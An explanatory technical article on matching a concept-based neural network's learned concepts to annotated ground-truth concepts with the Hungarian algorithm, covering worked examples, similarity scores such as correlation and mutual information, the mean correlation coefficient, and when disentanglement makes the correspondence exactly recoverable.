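# Matching learned concepts to ground-truth concepts with the Hungarian algorithm, and what happens when no exact match exists

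## Why must learned concepts be matched to annotated ones?

A concept-based model is a neural network that computes its answer in two steps. It first turns an input, such as a knee X-ray, into a short list of high-level properties called concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. It then computes a label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can therefore look at the concepts and see which ones led to it.

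That only works if each output of the first step has a known meaning. Some models learn from examples in which people have marked every concept, so the meanings are set from the start. Others learn from inputs and labels alone, so someone has to work out afterwards which output corresponds to which human concept. Researchers usually compare the outputs with a set of annotated examples and use the Hungarian algorithm to choose the one-to-one pairing with the best total fit.

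### Two digits in, one label out

Much of the research on this problem uses a toy task in which the input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. In MNIST-Add, the label is the sum of the two digits. In MNIST-SumParity, the label is only whether that sum is odd. An image of a 3 paired with an image of a 5 is therefore labeled 8 in the first task and "even" in the second. The concepts in both tasks are the two digits. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the aim as learning to classify digits without ever seeing a digit's own label.

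This section uses the notation of *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). The ground-truth concepts G = (G₁, G₂) are the digits a person would read in the images. The learned concepts C = (C₁, C₂) are the values the model outputs for those images. Both range over ten values, but a learned value need not represent the digit with the same number.

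- The concept map α takes the ground-truth concepts to the learned ones. The network itself takes images, not digits, so α is an average: α(g) = E[f(x) | g], where f(x) is the network's output for an image pair x and the average runs over all the image pairs that show the digits g. Averaging removes differences in handwriting. What remains is the output to expect when the true digits are, say, 3 and 5.
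- The inference layer β takes concept values to a label. For two digits it amounts to a table with ten rows and ten columns. In the correct table for MNIST-Add, the entry in row 3 and column 5 is 8.

If the network is consistent, meaning that every image of a given digit produces the same output, α is an ordinary function and the model's answer for digits g is β(α(g)). In the ideal case, α maps each digit to itself (a 3 comes out as 3) and β is the true rule.

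Researchers train such models in two ways. In one, they supply the rule of addition and the network learns only to read the digits. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes the standard arrangement: one small image network processes both positions, and its output for each image is a set of ten probabilities. To get the probability of a sum y, the model adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce it:

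P(y | x₁, x₂) = Σ p(c₁ | x₁) · p(c₂ | x₂), over all pairs with c₁ + c₂ = y.

For the label 3, the pairs are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Training raises the total probability of these four pairs, and this example alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

In the other arrangement, the model also has to learn the rule. The system in *Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) learns the digit classifier and the table of sums together from image pairs and their sums, which makes it the clearest example of the problem of names.

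### Why the outputs have no names

Training adjusts the network to make the correct label as probable as possible. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, depends on the label that comes out at the end, and so on α and β only in combination. Suppose that a trained model reads digits perfectly and has the correct table. Now pick any reshuffling σ of the ten output values. Rename the outputs of the classifier with σ, and reorder the rows and columns of the table to match. The new model consists of σ∘α and β∘σ⁻¹ (the symbol ∘ means "applied after"), and the two changes cancel:

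β∘σ⁻¹∘σ∘α = β∘α.

Suppose the reshuffled classifier outputs 8 for every image of a 4 and 3 for every image of a 7. The reordered table then has an 11 in row 8, column 3, so the model correctly answers 11 when shown a 4 and a 7. Its loss on every example is identical to that of the model whose outputs match the digits, however much data there is. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten outputs to the ten digits, and the loss has no term that favours the one in which every output matches its digit.

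Daniele and colleagues saw this in their own system when they made a confusion matrix, which counts how often each digit produces each output. Each row and each column had one large entry, so the network could tell the digits apart. But the large entries were scattered instead of lying along the diagonal, because training had assigned the internal symbols at random. Bortolotti and colleagues call learned concepts like these "anonymous".

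A network can swap whole concepts as well as their values. If a single network reads both images, C₁ may carry the digit on the right and C₂ the digit on the left, since a sum does not depend on the order. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a programmer who writes the rule of addition with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. The programmer will assume that the symbols mean what their names suggest, but a network trained with that rule may use the first ten for the right digit.

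Supplying the rule gives every output a name but does not guarantee that the name is correct. It does rule out some wrong concepts. With ordinary addition fixed in place, a classifier that outputs 8 for every 4 would give 16 for a pair of 4s, and training would penalise it. How many wrong concepts are ruled out depends on the rule. A parity rule ignores most of the differences between digits, so it leaves room for reasoning shortcuts, which are solutions with correct labels and wrong concepts.

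### Names before training, or after it

The direct remedy is to put the names into the training data. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained on triples: an input, its label, and a list of annotated concepts. For the knee X-rays, the list held ten clinical variables that radiologists had assessed. In the version of their method that trains both steps together, the loss is

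label error + λ · Σⱼ (error of output j against annotated concept j).

The sum on the right ties each output to a named concept. It penalises any difference between output 1 and the first concept in the list, such as "bone spurs", so a network with the same outputs in a different order would have a high loss. λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to zero, the concept terms vanish, leaving an ordinary network whose intermediate outputs can represent anything that helps predict the label.

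Naming an output in this way doesn't guarantee that it represents only the named concept. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) discusses concept leakage, where an output trained to represent one concept also picks up information about others. Even so, the person reading the model knows which concept each output is supposed to represent and can check the output against that concept.

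Annotating concepts is expensive, and most datasets come with labels only. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that, in the worst case, ruling out every wrong solution would take annotations for all possible combinations of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Some researchers now have large pretrained models write the annotations, which is cheaper but introduces new errors. Others train without concept annotations and accept outputs without concept names.

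Unsupervised methods still need annotation, but only after they have learned the variables. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) starts from methods that learn the hidden variables behind the data without labels. Typically these methods can recover the variables only up to a permutation and a separate transformation of each one, which means that their order and scales are unknown. A second stage then uses annotated examples to find the order and to fit, for each concept, a function that converts the learned scale into the human one. The hope is that this stage needs few examples, just as a handful of labelled 4s is enough to show that a classifier outputs 8 for every 4.

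### What depends on the names

The most obvious use for concept names is in reading the inference layer. In many concept-based models this layer is a weighted sum, and an explanation of a decision is a list of concepts with their activations and weights. An accurate statement such as "Unit 7 was active and counts strongly towards severe arthritis" explains nothing to a radiologist who does not know what unit 7 detects. Logical rules also need named concepts. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) reports rules learned on MNIST addition, for instance that two zeros add up to zero. To print these rules in terms of digits, the researchers first had to translate the network's concept numbers into digits.

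People also need to know what the learned symbols mean to write new rules. If someone supplied the addition rule and the digits are named correctly, they can replace addition with subtraction and reuse the digit classifier unchanged. Daniele and colleagues could not just write a subtraction table for their system, because the classifier's symbols did not follow human numbering. Instead, they gave the model a blank table and retrained it with one example for each pair of digits.

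People also want to correct concepts by hand. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees that what the model took for a bone spur is an artefact of the image. She changes that one value, and the second step recomputes the diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) treats such corrections as one of the main practical benefits of these models, and considers users who can correct only a limited number of concepts per case. But the radiologist has to know which value to change. If the outputs are unnamed, she might switch off the joint-space unit by mistake and get a new diagnosis that looks just as authoritative as the old one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this dependence. The researchers raised the units for the concepts present in each image, then did the same with the link between concept labels and units scrambled, keeping the number of positive concepts per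 image the same. They conclude that the benefit of the correction relies on the alignment between names and units.

Scoring the concepts also requires matching. Concept accuracy is the share of learned concept values that agree with the annotations, so it is meaningful only once the learned values have been matched to the annotated ones. Label accuracy doesn't require this step because the labels are given. A random reshuffling of ten values leaves one of them in place on average, so a flawless digit classifier with shuffled outputs would score about 10% on a balanced test set, no better than guessing. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore align the outputs with the annotations before they compute any concept score. They also use the alignment to evaluate the inference layer, by translating the annotated digits into the model's own symbols, feeding them to β, and checking the resulting labels.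 An error in the matching thus affects both scores, and a good inference layer can look bad because it received the wrong symbols.

### Disentanglement and the claim under test

So far, we have assumed that the model's outputs are right apart from their names. This condition is called disentanglement. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as requiring each learned concept to equal a single ground-truth concept up to an invertible transformation, meaning a relabelling of values that can be undone. The shuffled digit classifier meets this condition because C₁ depends on only one digit and gives different outputs for different digits.

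A learned output can fail to match a single concept in two ways. It may mix several concepts. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues give the example of a unit that blends head tilt, hair colour and nose size, which a user cannot name. Or it may depend on one concept but lose part of it, like a unit that encodes only whether a digit is odd.

Definitions of disentanglement differ on the second case. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) count a representation as disentangled if, roughly, each learned variable carries information about at most one true factor. The odd-or-even unit meets this definition, although the digit can't be recovered from it. It fails the stricter definition of Bortolotti and colleagues, which is the one that matters for matching.

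They claim that when disentanglement holds, Hungarian matching recovers the mapping between G and C exactly, and that otherwise the mapping is "arbitrarily difficult to recover". They state this in a single sentence as a reason to want disentanglement, not as a theorem.

The guarantee for disentangled concepts is a definite, checkable statement about an algorithm. The statement about all other cases is vaguer, because "difficult" could cover quite different situations. If a network gives the same output for 4s and 9s, no renaming can separate them, so no exact correspondence exists. But if a network processes both images together and outputs C₁ = (G₁ + G₂) mod 10, the last digit of the sum, and C₂ = G₂, both concepts can be recovered, since subtracting C₂ from C₁ modulo 10 gives G₁. C₁ still doesn't correspond to either digit alone, so a method that pairs each output with one concept cannot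 represent this relationship.

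## How does Hungarian matching find the best correspondence?

Suppose a model has learned three unnamed units from knee X-rays. Radiologists have marked three concepts on a set of test images: bone spurs, a narrowed joint space and hardened bone. A researcher scores every concept against every unit, for example by correlating the radiologists' marks with the unit's output over all the test images. The nine scores form a similarity matrix S, in which S(i, j) is the score of concept i against unit j. Here is a made-up example:

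| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1: bone spurs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Concept 2: narrowed joint space | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Concept 3: hardened bone | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The goal is to pair each concept with a different unit so that the scores of the pairs add up to as much as possible. With k concepts and k units, this means finding the permutation π that maximises

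S(1, π(1)) + S(2, π(2)) + … + S(k, π(k)),

where π(i) is the unit paired with concept i. This is the assignment problem. Textbooks usually state it in terms of workers, jobs and costs, and minimise the total cost. Multiplying every similarity by −1 turns it into a cost, so the same algorithms solve both versions. If there are more units than concepts, the matrix is no longer square and some units stay unpaired.

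### Why the highest scores are not enough

The simplest method is to name each unit after the concept it scores highest on, but in the example this would name both units 1 and 2 "bone spurs" and leave no unit for the joint space. Choosing the highest-scoring unit in each concept's row also fails, because bone spurs and the joint space both score highest on unit 1, which leaves unit 2 without a name.

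Greedy matching avoids such collisions by taking the highest score in the matrix, crossing out its row and column, and repeating. Here it first matches bone spurs to unit 1 (0.90), then hardened bone to unit 3 (0.70). Only unit 2 is left for the joint space (0.30), so the total is 1.90.

With three concepts there are only six possible pairings, so it is easy to check them all:

| Unit for bone spurs | Unit for joint space | Unit for hardened bone | Total |
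|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | **2.35** |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |

The best pairing matches unit 1 with narrowed joint space and unit 2 with bone spurs. Compared with greedy matching, the score for bone spurs falls by 0.10 and the score for narrowed joint space rises by 0.55. Unit 1 is named "narrowed joint space" even though it scores slightly higher on bone spurs, because a unit's name depends on the whole matrix and not just on its own column.

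When all scores are non-negative, the greedy total is always at least half of the best total, because each greedy pick blocks at most two pairs of the best assignment, and neither can score higher than the pick itself. This bound doesn't guarantee that units get the same names as in the best assignment. In the example, the greedy total is 81% of the best total, but two of the three units get different names.

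There are k! ways to pair k learned concepts one-to-one with k ground-truth concepts, so checking every pairing becomes impractical as k grows. For 20 concepts, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 77 years. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps proportional to k³, which is 8,000 for 20 concepts.

### The algorithm, step by step

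Harold Kuhn published the algorithm in 1955 and named it for two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose earlier results he used. James Munkres showed in 1957 that its running time grows only polynomially with k, which is why some papers call it the Munkres algorithm. Later refinements reduced the number of steps from order k⁴ to order k³. Carl Gustav Jacobi had already solved the assignment problem in the 19th century. His solution appeared in Latin in 1890, after his death, but its connection to Kuhn's method became known only in 2006.

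The algorithm gives every row i a price uᵢ and every column j a price vⱼ. The prices must always satisfy one rule: for every entry of the matrix,

uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ S(i, j).

An entry is *tight* if the two sides are equal. The algorithm makes pairs only at tight entries. When no usable tight entry is left, it changes the prices to create one. The algorithm runs as follows on the knee matrix.

1. Set each row price to the highest score in the row, which gives 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70. Set all column prices to 0. The tight entries are bone spurs with unit 1, joint space with unit 1, and hardened bone with unit 3.
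2. Pair bone spurs with unit 1. The joint space now has a problem, since its only tight entry is also in column 1.
3. Look for the cheapest way out. Either the joint space or bone spurs has to use another unit. For each option, work out how far the entry is from being tight. For the joint space, the gap is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 at unit 2 and 0.65 at unit 3. For bone spurs, it is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 at unit 2 and 0.80 at unit 3. The smallest gap is 0.10.
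4. Lower the prices of both rows by 0.10 and raise the price of unit 1 by 0.10. The row prices are now 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the column prices are 0.10, 0 and 0. The two changes cancel in column 1, so both of its tight entries stay tight. Bone spurs with unit 2 becomes tight as well.
5. Move bone spurs to unit 2, which is free, and pair the joint space with unit 1. A chain of moves like this is an *augmenting path*, and it always adds one pair to the matching.
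6. Pair hardened bone with unit 3. Every concept now has a unit, so the algorithm stops.

With careful bookkeeping, the algorithm takes at most about k³ operations. It runs for k rounds, because each round adds one pair. Within a round, each price change makes at least one more column reachable, so the algorithm finds a free column after at most k changes. Each change takes about k operations, so a round takes at most about k².

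The final prices also prove that no other pairing does better. Any complete pairing uses every row once and every column once. If we add up the rule for all of its pairs, we get

total of the pairing ≤ (sum of all row prices) + (sum of all column prices).

For the knee matrix, the right-hand side is 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 = 2.35, so no pairing can total more than 2.35. The pairing the algorithm found reaches this limit, with 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.35. To check this, a reader only has to compare the price sum at each of the nine entries with the score there. The sums are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80 in the first row, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.75 in the second, and 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70 in the third, and none is below the corresponding score.

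The tight entries also show that the solution is unique. A pairing reaches 2.35 only if all its entries are tight. The joint space has only one tight entry, at unit 1, so bone spurs must be matched to unit 2 and hardened bone to unit 3. In other matrices, several pairings can tie for the best total, and the algorithm then returns one of them arbitrarily.

This proves only that the pairing is the best one for the numbers in the matrix. Whether it is also the true pairing depends on how the researcher computed those numbers.

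### Choosing the similarity score

The usual choice is the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between two variables is to a straight line:

corr(G, C) = cov(G, C) / (sd(G) · sd(C)).

Here cov is the covariance and sd is the standard deviation, both computed over the test examples. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't change when a constant is added to a unit's output or the output is multiplied by a positive number, so the unit's arbitrary scale doesn't matter.

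Pearson correlation falls below 1 when the relationship between the unit and the concept is curved. Suppose a concept takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a unit outputs their cubes, −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8. Each output corresponds to exactly one concept value, but the correlation is only 0.94. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values rather than the values, so it is exactly 1 here. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit in which one learned variable is the cube of the resistance and another is the hyperbolic sine of the voltage. Each is an increasing function of a single quantity, so its Spearman correlation with that quantity is 1.

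Researchers often take the absolute value of the correlation before matching. For example, the output of a unit that measures the width of the joint space falls as narrowing gets worse, so its correlation with "narrowed joint space" might be −0.95. Signed scores would make this unit look like almost the worst possible match, although it contains nearly all the information about the concept. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) gives this sign ambiguity of learned variables as its reason for using absolute values. Anyone who later uses the matched unit still needs to know the sign. For example, a doctor who wants to correct the model to indicate more narrowing must turn the width down.

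Correlation is an awkward measure for categories. It treats the output 8 as twice the output 4, which is meaningless if training assigned the symbols at random. Mutual information avoids this. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(G; C) = Σ p(g, c) · log₂ [ p(g, c) / (p(g) · p(c)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of a true value g and a learned value c. Only the probabilities enter the formula, so renaming the values changes nothing. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier with a different output for each digit has a mutual information of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits with the true digit, however scrambled its symbols are. A unit that only registers whether the digit is odd has 1 bit.

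When matching individual values, we can use the confusion matrix of digits against output symbols as S. The best total is the number of images that the classifier gets right after the most favourable renaming of its symbols. If 980 of 1,000 test images fall in the matched cells, the accuracy after matching is 98%.

Deep clustering uses the same computation to measure how well the groups a network finds in unlabelled images agree with known classes. The rows are classes, the columns are clusters, and the share of images in the matched cells is the clustering accuracy (ACC). *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026) lists ACC among the usual scores for deep generative clustering.

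The algorithm works the same way with any of these scores, but the best pairing may depend on the score. Each one detects only some kinds of relationship, so a true match can get a low value if the researcher picks the wrong score.

### Matching concepts and matching values

The knee example required matching units to concepts, and the digit example required matching output symbols to digits. Both kinds of matching can be needed at once, as when a two-digit model swaps the digits and also shuffles their values. The formal definition in Bortolotti and colleagues therefore uses a permutation π to reorder the concepts and an invertible function ψⱼ for each concept to rename its values.

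There are 2 × (10!)² ways to fill in both parts for the two-digit model, or about 26 trillion. But there's no need to search them jointly. For each of the four combinations of a true digit and an output, one can make a ten-by-ten table of counts, find the best renaming of values with the Hungarian algorithm, and record its total. These four totals form a two-by-two matrix, and a fifth matching on that matrix pairs the outputs with the digits. The result is the best overall, because the total is a sum with one term for each pair, and the best renaming inside a pair doesn't depend on the other pairs. (If a single network reads both images, one renaming has to serve for both digits, so the counts from the two positions belong in a common table.)

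It isn't immediately clear which of the two questions Bortolotti and colleagues answer in their experiments. The main text of their paper describes a permutation that maximises the Pearson correlation "across concepts". According to Appendix A.4, they compute the matrix R, with Rᵢⱼ = corr(Gᵢ, Cⱼ), on the test data and then use the Hungarian algorithm to infer a permutation "between concept values". Their example is a true "red" that corresponds to a predicted "blue".

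The two descriptions agree if each value counts as a separate yes-or-no concept. An example in the appendix supports this reading, with G₁ standing for whether the colour is red and C₁ for whether it is blue. So the matching in A.4 is between values, although the paper uses π both for this permutation and for the reordering of whole concepts in the definition.

For the digit tasks, matching values is enough. All the models in the experiments process each image separately with the same network, so the first output always comes from the first image and only the ten symbols need names.

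Their third task uses Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes in which every object has one of eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes, making 15 values in total. The appendix doesn't specify whether there is one matching over all 15 values or a separate one for each property. The difference could matter because a single matching could pair a colour with a shape, which renaming values within a property could never do.

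The formula in A.4 has no absolute value signs, which is the right choice for matching values. Consider the two sizes in Clevr, "large" and "small", and a model that recognises both perfectly. The indicator for a true "large" has a correlation of 1 with the output "large" and −1 with the output "small". With signed scores, the correct pairing totals 2 and the swapped pairing totals −2. With absolute values, all four entries are 1 and both pairings total 2, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. Absolute values are useful for finding which unit carries the concept of size, because the sign doesn't matter there.

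### The mean correlation coefficient

Once the algorithm has found the best pairing, the average score of the pairs is a natural summary of how well the units match the concepts. When the scores are absolute correlations, this average is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (1/k) · max over π of Σᵢ |corr(Gᵢ, C_π(i))|.

For the knee matrix it is 2.35 / 3 ≈ 0.78. If every unit were an exact linear function of its own concept, it would be 1.

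The score comes from research on independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover source signals from mixed recordings. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) generated 20 artificial signals and mixed them with a neural network. They then trained a second network to identify which time window each data point came from, and applied linear ICA to the features it learned.

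To test whether this recovered the sources, they computed "mean correlation coefficients" between the estimates and a fixed transformation of each true signal. Their own method recovered only the magnitude of each signal in this simulation, so to make the comparison fair they took absolute values of the signals estimated by competing methods, not of the correlations. For one competitor, they kept the 20 estimated components most highly correlated with the sources. The passage that introduces the score does not mention the assignment problem.

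*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) also used correlations between sources and learned variables to measure how well a model had recovered the sources. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) described the full procedure, which is to compute the correlation of every component of one vector with every component of the other, solve a linear sum assignment problem (another name for the assignment problem), and average the correlations of the matched pairs. They suggest the auction algorithm, but any exact solver reaches the same best total. They also describe the score as invariant to component-wise transformations, but for Pearson correlation this holds only if the transformations are linear.

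Khemakhem and colleagues also used the score without annotated concepts. They trained the same model 20 times on image collections such as MNIST, from different random starting points, and matched the units of one run with those of another. They found the permutation on one half of the test images and computed the score on the other half, so chance correlations in the first half could not inflate the result. A high MCC here shows that training produces similar units each time, but not that any of them corresponds to a human concept.

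By 2026 the procedure had become routine. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as standard practice and gives it as a short algorithm that computes absolute correlations, applies Munkres, and takes the average. For data from several domains, such as separate sources of measurements, *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports one MCC for all the data and adds a version that measures recovery within each domain. Joshi and colleagues reviewed the literature and selected MCC, in both Pearson and Spearman versions, as one of the three most common scores for this purpose, but they also show that it can be misleading.

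Some scores called MCC don't use one-to-one matching. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) picks the unit with the highest absolute correlation for each concept separately, then averages their correlations on new data. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a small network to predict each true variable from each learned one, then takes the best result for each true variable. Both rules can match two concepts to the same unit. In the knee matrix, picking the best unit for each concept would use unit 1 for both bone spurs and the joint space, ignore unit 2, and give an average of 2.45 / 3 ≈ 0.82 instead of 0.78.

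## When is the recovered correspondence exact?

The Hungarian algorithm always returns the pairing with the highest total, even for a model whose units match no human concept. To get the true correspondence, one has to exist, and the similarity score has to be able to detect it. Bortolotti and colleagues specify what has to exist in their Definition 3.3. They say that a model has the *intended semantics* if there is a permutation π of the concepts and an invertible function ψⱼ for each learned concept such that

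α = ψ ∘ P_π

β = β* ∘ P_π⁻¹ ∘ ψ⁻¹.

Here P_π puts the concepts in the order given by π, ψ applies each ψⱼ to the values of its own concept, and β* is the correct inference layer, such as the true table of sums.

Suppose a single network processes both images in an MNIST-Add example, which show a 3 and a 5. P_π swaps the digits to give (5, 3). Then ψ₁ renames 5 to 0 and ψ₂ renames 3 to 7, so the network outputs (0, 7). The inference layer undoes the renaming to recover (5, 3), swaps the digits back to (3, 5), and looks up the sum, 8. This reversal works for every combination of digits, including those missing from the training data, so a model with the intended semantics always predicts the correct label.

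The matching depends only on the first equation, which is the disentanglement condition. A model can satisfy it and still violate the second. Suppose the training data for the parity task never contain an even digit followed by an odd one. The loss then doesn't depend on the table entries for those pairs, so a model could identify every digit correctly and still have wrong entries there. Matching would still name all ten symbols correctly, and anyone who read the table with those names could spot the wrong entries.

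Since α(g) is an average over all images that show the digits g, the condition on α requires the network to give the same output for every image of a given digit, however badly written. A classifier that misreads one image in fifty doesn't meet this condition. The proof below assumes the condition holds, and the discussion after it covers the effect of errors.

### Why the true pairing wins

Take any similarity score that is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the unit is an invertible function of the concept in the annotated data. Suppose the model has k concepts and k units and is disentangled, so that each concept i has one unit π(i) that carries it.

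Every true pair scores 1, so the true pairing has a total of k. Any other pairing also adds up k scores, none above 1, so its total can't be higher. Setting the Hungarian algorithm's dual variables to 1 for every row and 0 for every column gives the same proof, because they add up to k.

The true pairing is the only best one exactly when no two ground-truth concepts determine each other in the annotated data. Any other pairing that tied with it would need every score to be 1, and would match some concept i to a unit that encodes a different concept m. That unit would be an invertible function of both i and m, so the two concepts would determine each other. Conversely, if two concepts determine each other, swapping their units leaves the total at k, so the pairings tie.

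In the knee example, this would fail if the patients with bone spurs were exactly the patients with a narrowed joint space. The radiologists' marks for the two concepts would then be identical, so no method could determine from those patients which unit detects which concept. A single patient with bone spurs and a normal joint space would be enough to distinguish the two.

Once each unit has its concept, the annotated examples show what each of its output values means.

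Conversely, if the best total is k, every matched unit is an invertible function of its concept on the annotated examples, and if the best total is lower, no exact correspondence exists. The matching calculation therefore also tests whether an exact correspondence exists.

The proof barely uses the Hungarian algorithm. In the exact case without ties, each row of the matrix contains a single 1, so picking the highest score in each row gives the same answer. The algorithm is useful when the scores are imperfect and two or more rows have their highest score in the same column. The first half of the claim by Bortolotti and colleagues, that disentanglement makes the mapping exactly recoverable, is therefore correct under two conditions that their sentence omits. The score has to reach 1 for every invertible relabelling and for nothing else, and the concepts have to vary separately in the data.

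### Scores that miss a true match

The most common score, Pearson correlation, doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose radiologists grade bone spurs from 0 to 3, and a unit outputs 1, 3, 0 and 2 for these four grades. The relabelling is invertible, so the unit contains everything there is to know about the grade. If the grades are equally common, both variables have a mean of 1.5, and their deviations from it are:

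| Grade | Output | Grade − 1.5 | Output − 1.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. Spearman correlation is also 0, because these values are evenly spaced and ranking them doesn't change the correlation.

This is an extreme case, but perfect correlations are just as rare. Of the 24 ways to relabel four values, two have a correlation of 0 and only two, the original order and its reverse, have an absolute correlation of 1. For the ten digits, the squared correlation averages 1/9 over all relabellings. A classifier that separates the digits perfectly but has randomly permuted labels will thus typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, with the true digit.

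A low score for the true pair can make the matching wrong. Suppose two concepts A and B both range from 0 to 3, and units 1 and 2 carry them perfectly, both with the relabelling above. If A and B are independent, all four correlations are 0 and the algorithm returns an arbitrary pairing. Now suppose the concepts are related. In half of the examples, B takes whichever value unit 2 relabels to the value of A. (When A is 0, for instance, B is 2, and unit 2 outputs 0.) In the other half, B is random. The absolute correlations are then:

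| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concept B | 0.5 | 0 |

The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with unit 2 and B with unit 1, which is backwards, and the resulting MCC is 0.5. More data wouldn't help, because these are the true correlations, not estimates.

One remedy is to treat each value as its own yes-or-no variable, which is known as one-hot encoding. "The grade is 0" becomes one variable, "the grade is 1" another, and so on, and likewise for the outputs. For the bone-spur unit, the correlations between these variables are:

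| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | −0.33 | **1** | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Grade 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | **1** |
| Grade 2 | **1** | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Grade 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 | **1** | −0.33 |

Hungarian matching on this table finds the relabelling. The average of the four matched correlations is 1, which is possible only if every grade has its own output. This average therefore has both properties that the proof requires, and we can use it as the score for pairing whole concepts with units. For the same reason, the procedure in the appendix of Bortolotti and colleagues is sound for the digit tasks, where they match values, but it would not be sound if they correlated the digits' numerical codes.

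Another remedy is normalised mutual information. Mutual information ignores the names of the values, but its maximum depends on how many values there are and how often each occurs. Dividing by the larger of the two entropies fixes the maximum at 1:

NMI(G, C) = I(G; C) / max(H(G), H(C)), where H(G) = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g).

The entropy H(G) is the amount of information needed to specify G. The ratio is 1 only if C determines G and G determines C, which is the condition in the proof. A unit that registers only whether a digit is odd has 1 bit of information about a digit that takes 3.32 bits to specify, so it scores 0.30. Some versions divide by the smaller entropy instead, which would give the same unit a score of 1 even though the digit can't be recovered from it.

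Plain mutual information would find the right pairing too, because the true pairing's scores then add up to the sum of the concept entropies, which no pairing can exceed. But a reader can't tell whether a single score of 2.1 bits is perfect without looking up that concept's entropy.

### How many exact solutions there are

Bortolotti and colleagues also count the solutions that have the intended semantics. Let |Gᵢ| be the number of values of concept i, and let m(ξ) be the number of concepts that have exactly ξ values. The count is

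(product of m(ξ)! over all the different sizes ξ) × (product of |Gᵢ|! over all concepts).

The first factor is the number of ways to reorder the concepts, and the second is the number of ways to rename the values within each concept. Only concepts with the same number of values can be swapped, because no invertible function can map eight colours onto three shapes.

Two ten-valued digits give 2! × (10!)², the same 26 trillion as before. For one object in the Clevr scenes, with eight possible colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes, the formula gives 2! × 8! × 3! × 2! × 2! = 1,935,360. The first 2! arises because material and size both have two values, so a model may use its "material" output for size.

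All these solutions make the same predictions, and labels alone can't distinguish them. Matching picks out the right one without listing them.

When the rule is supplied, it gives each symbol a meaning in advance, so Bortolotti and colleagues accept only the solution in which every output equals its own concept. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a programmer whose left-digit symbols end up standing for the right digit. Addition doesn't depend on order, so the programmer's model satisfies both equations of Definition 3.3, and matching could recover the swap. But when the rule is supplied, this model counts as a reasoning shortcut.

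### How few examples can be enough

If the correspondence is exact, very few annotated examples can identify it. Consider the two-digit model with its 26 trillion possibilities, and suppose we can choose which image pairs to annotate. Start with the nine pairs

(0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6), (6, 7), (7, 8), (8, 9).

The examples show nine of the ten values in each position, and the tenth follows by elimination. But the right digit is always the left digit plus one, so the two concepts determine each other and we can't tell which output reads which image. Adding the pair (0, 5) resolves this, because the output that reads the left image gives the same value for (0, 1) and (0, 5), while the other output changes.

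Ten examples are also the minimum. We need to see at least nine different values in each position. With only nine examples, no value could repeat within a position, so the two digits would again determine each other.

Annotated examples are usually a random sample, so it takes more of them to cover every value. With ten equally common digits, about 51 random images give a 95% chance of seeing all ten. The number needed depends mainly on the rarest value. If a value occurs in 1% of examples, it takes about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

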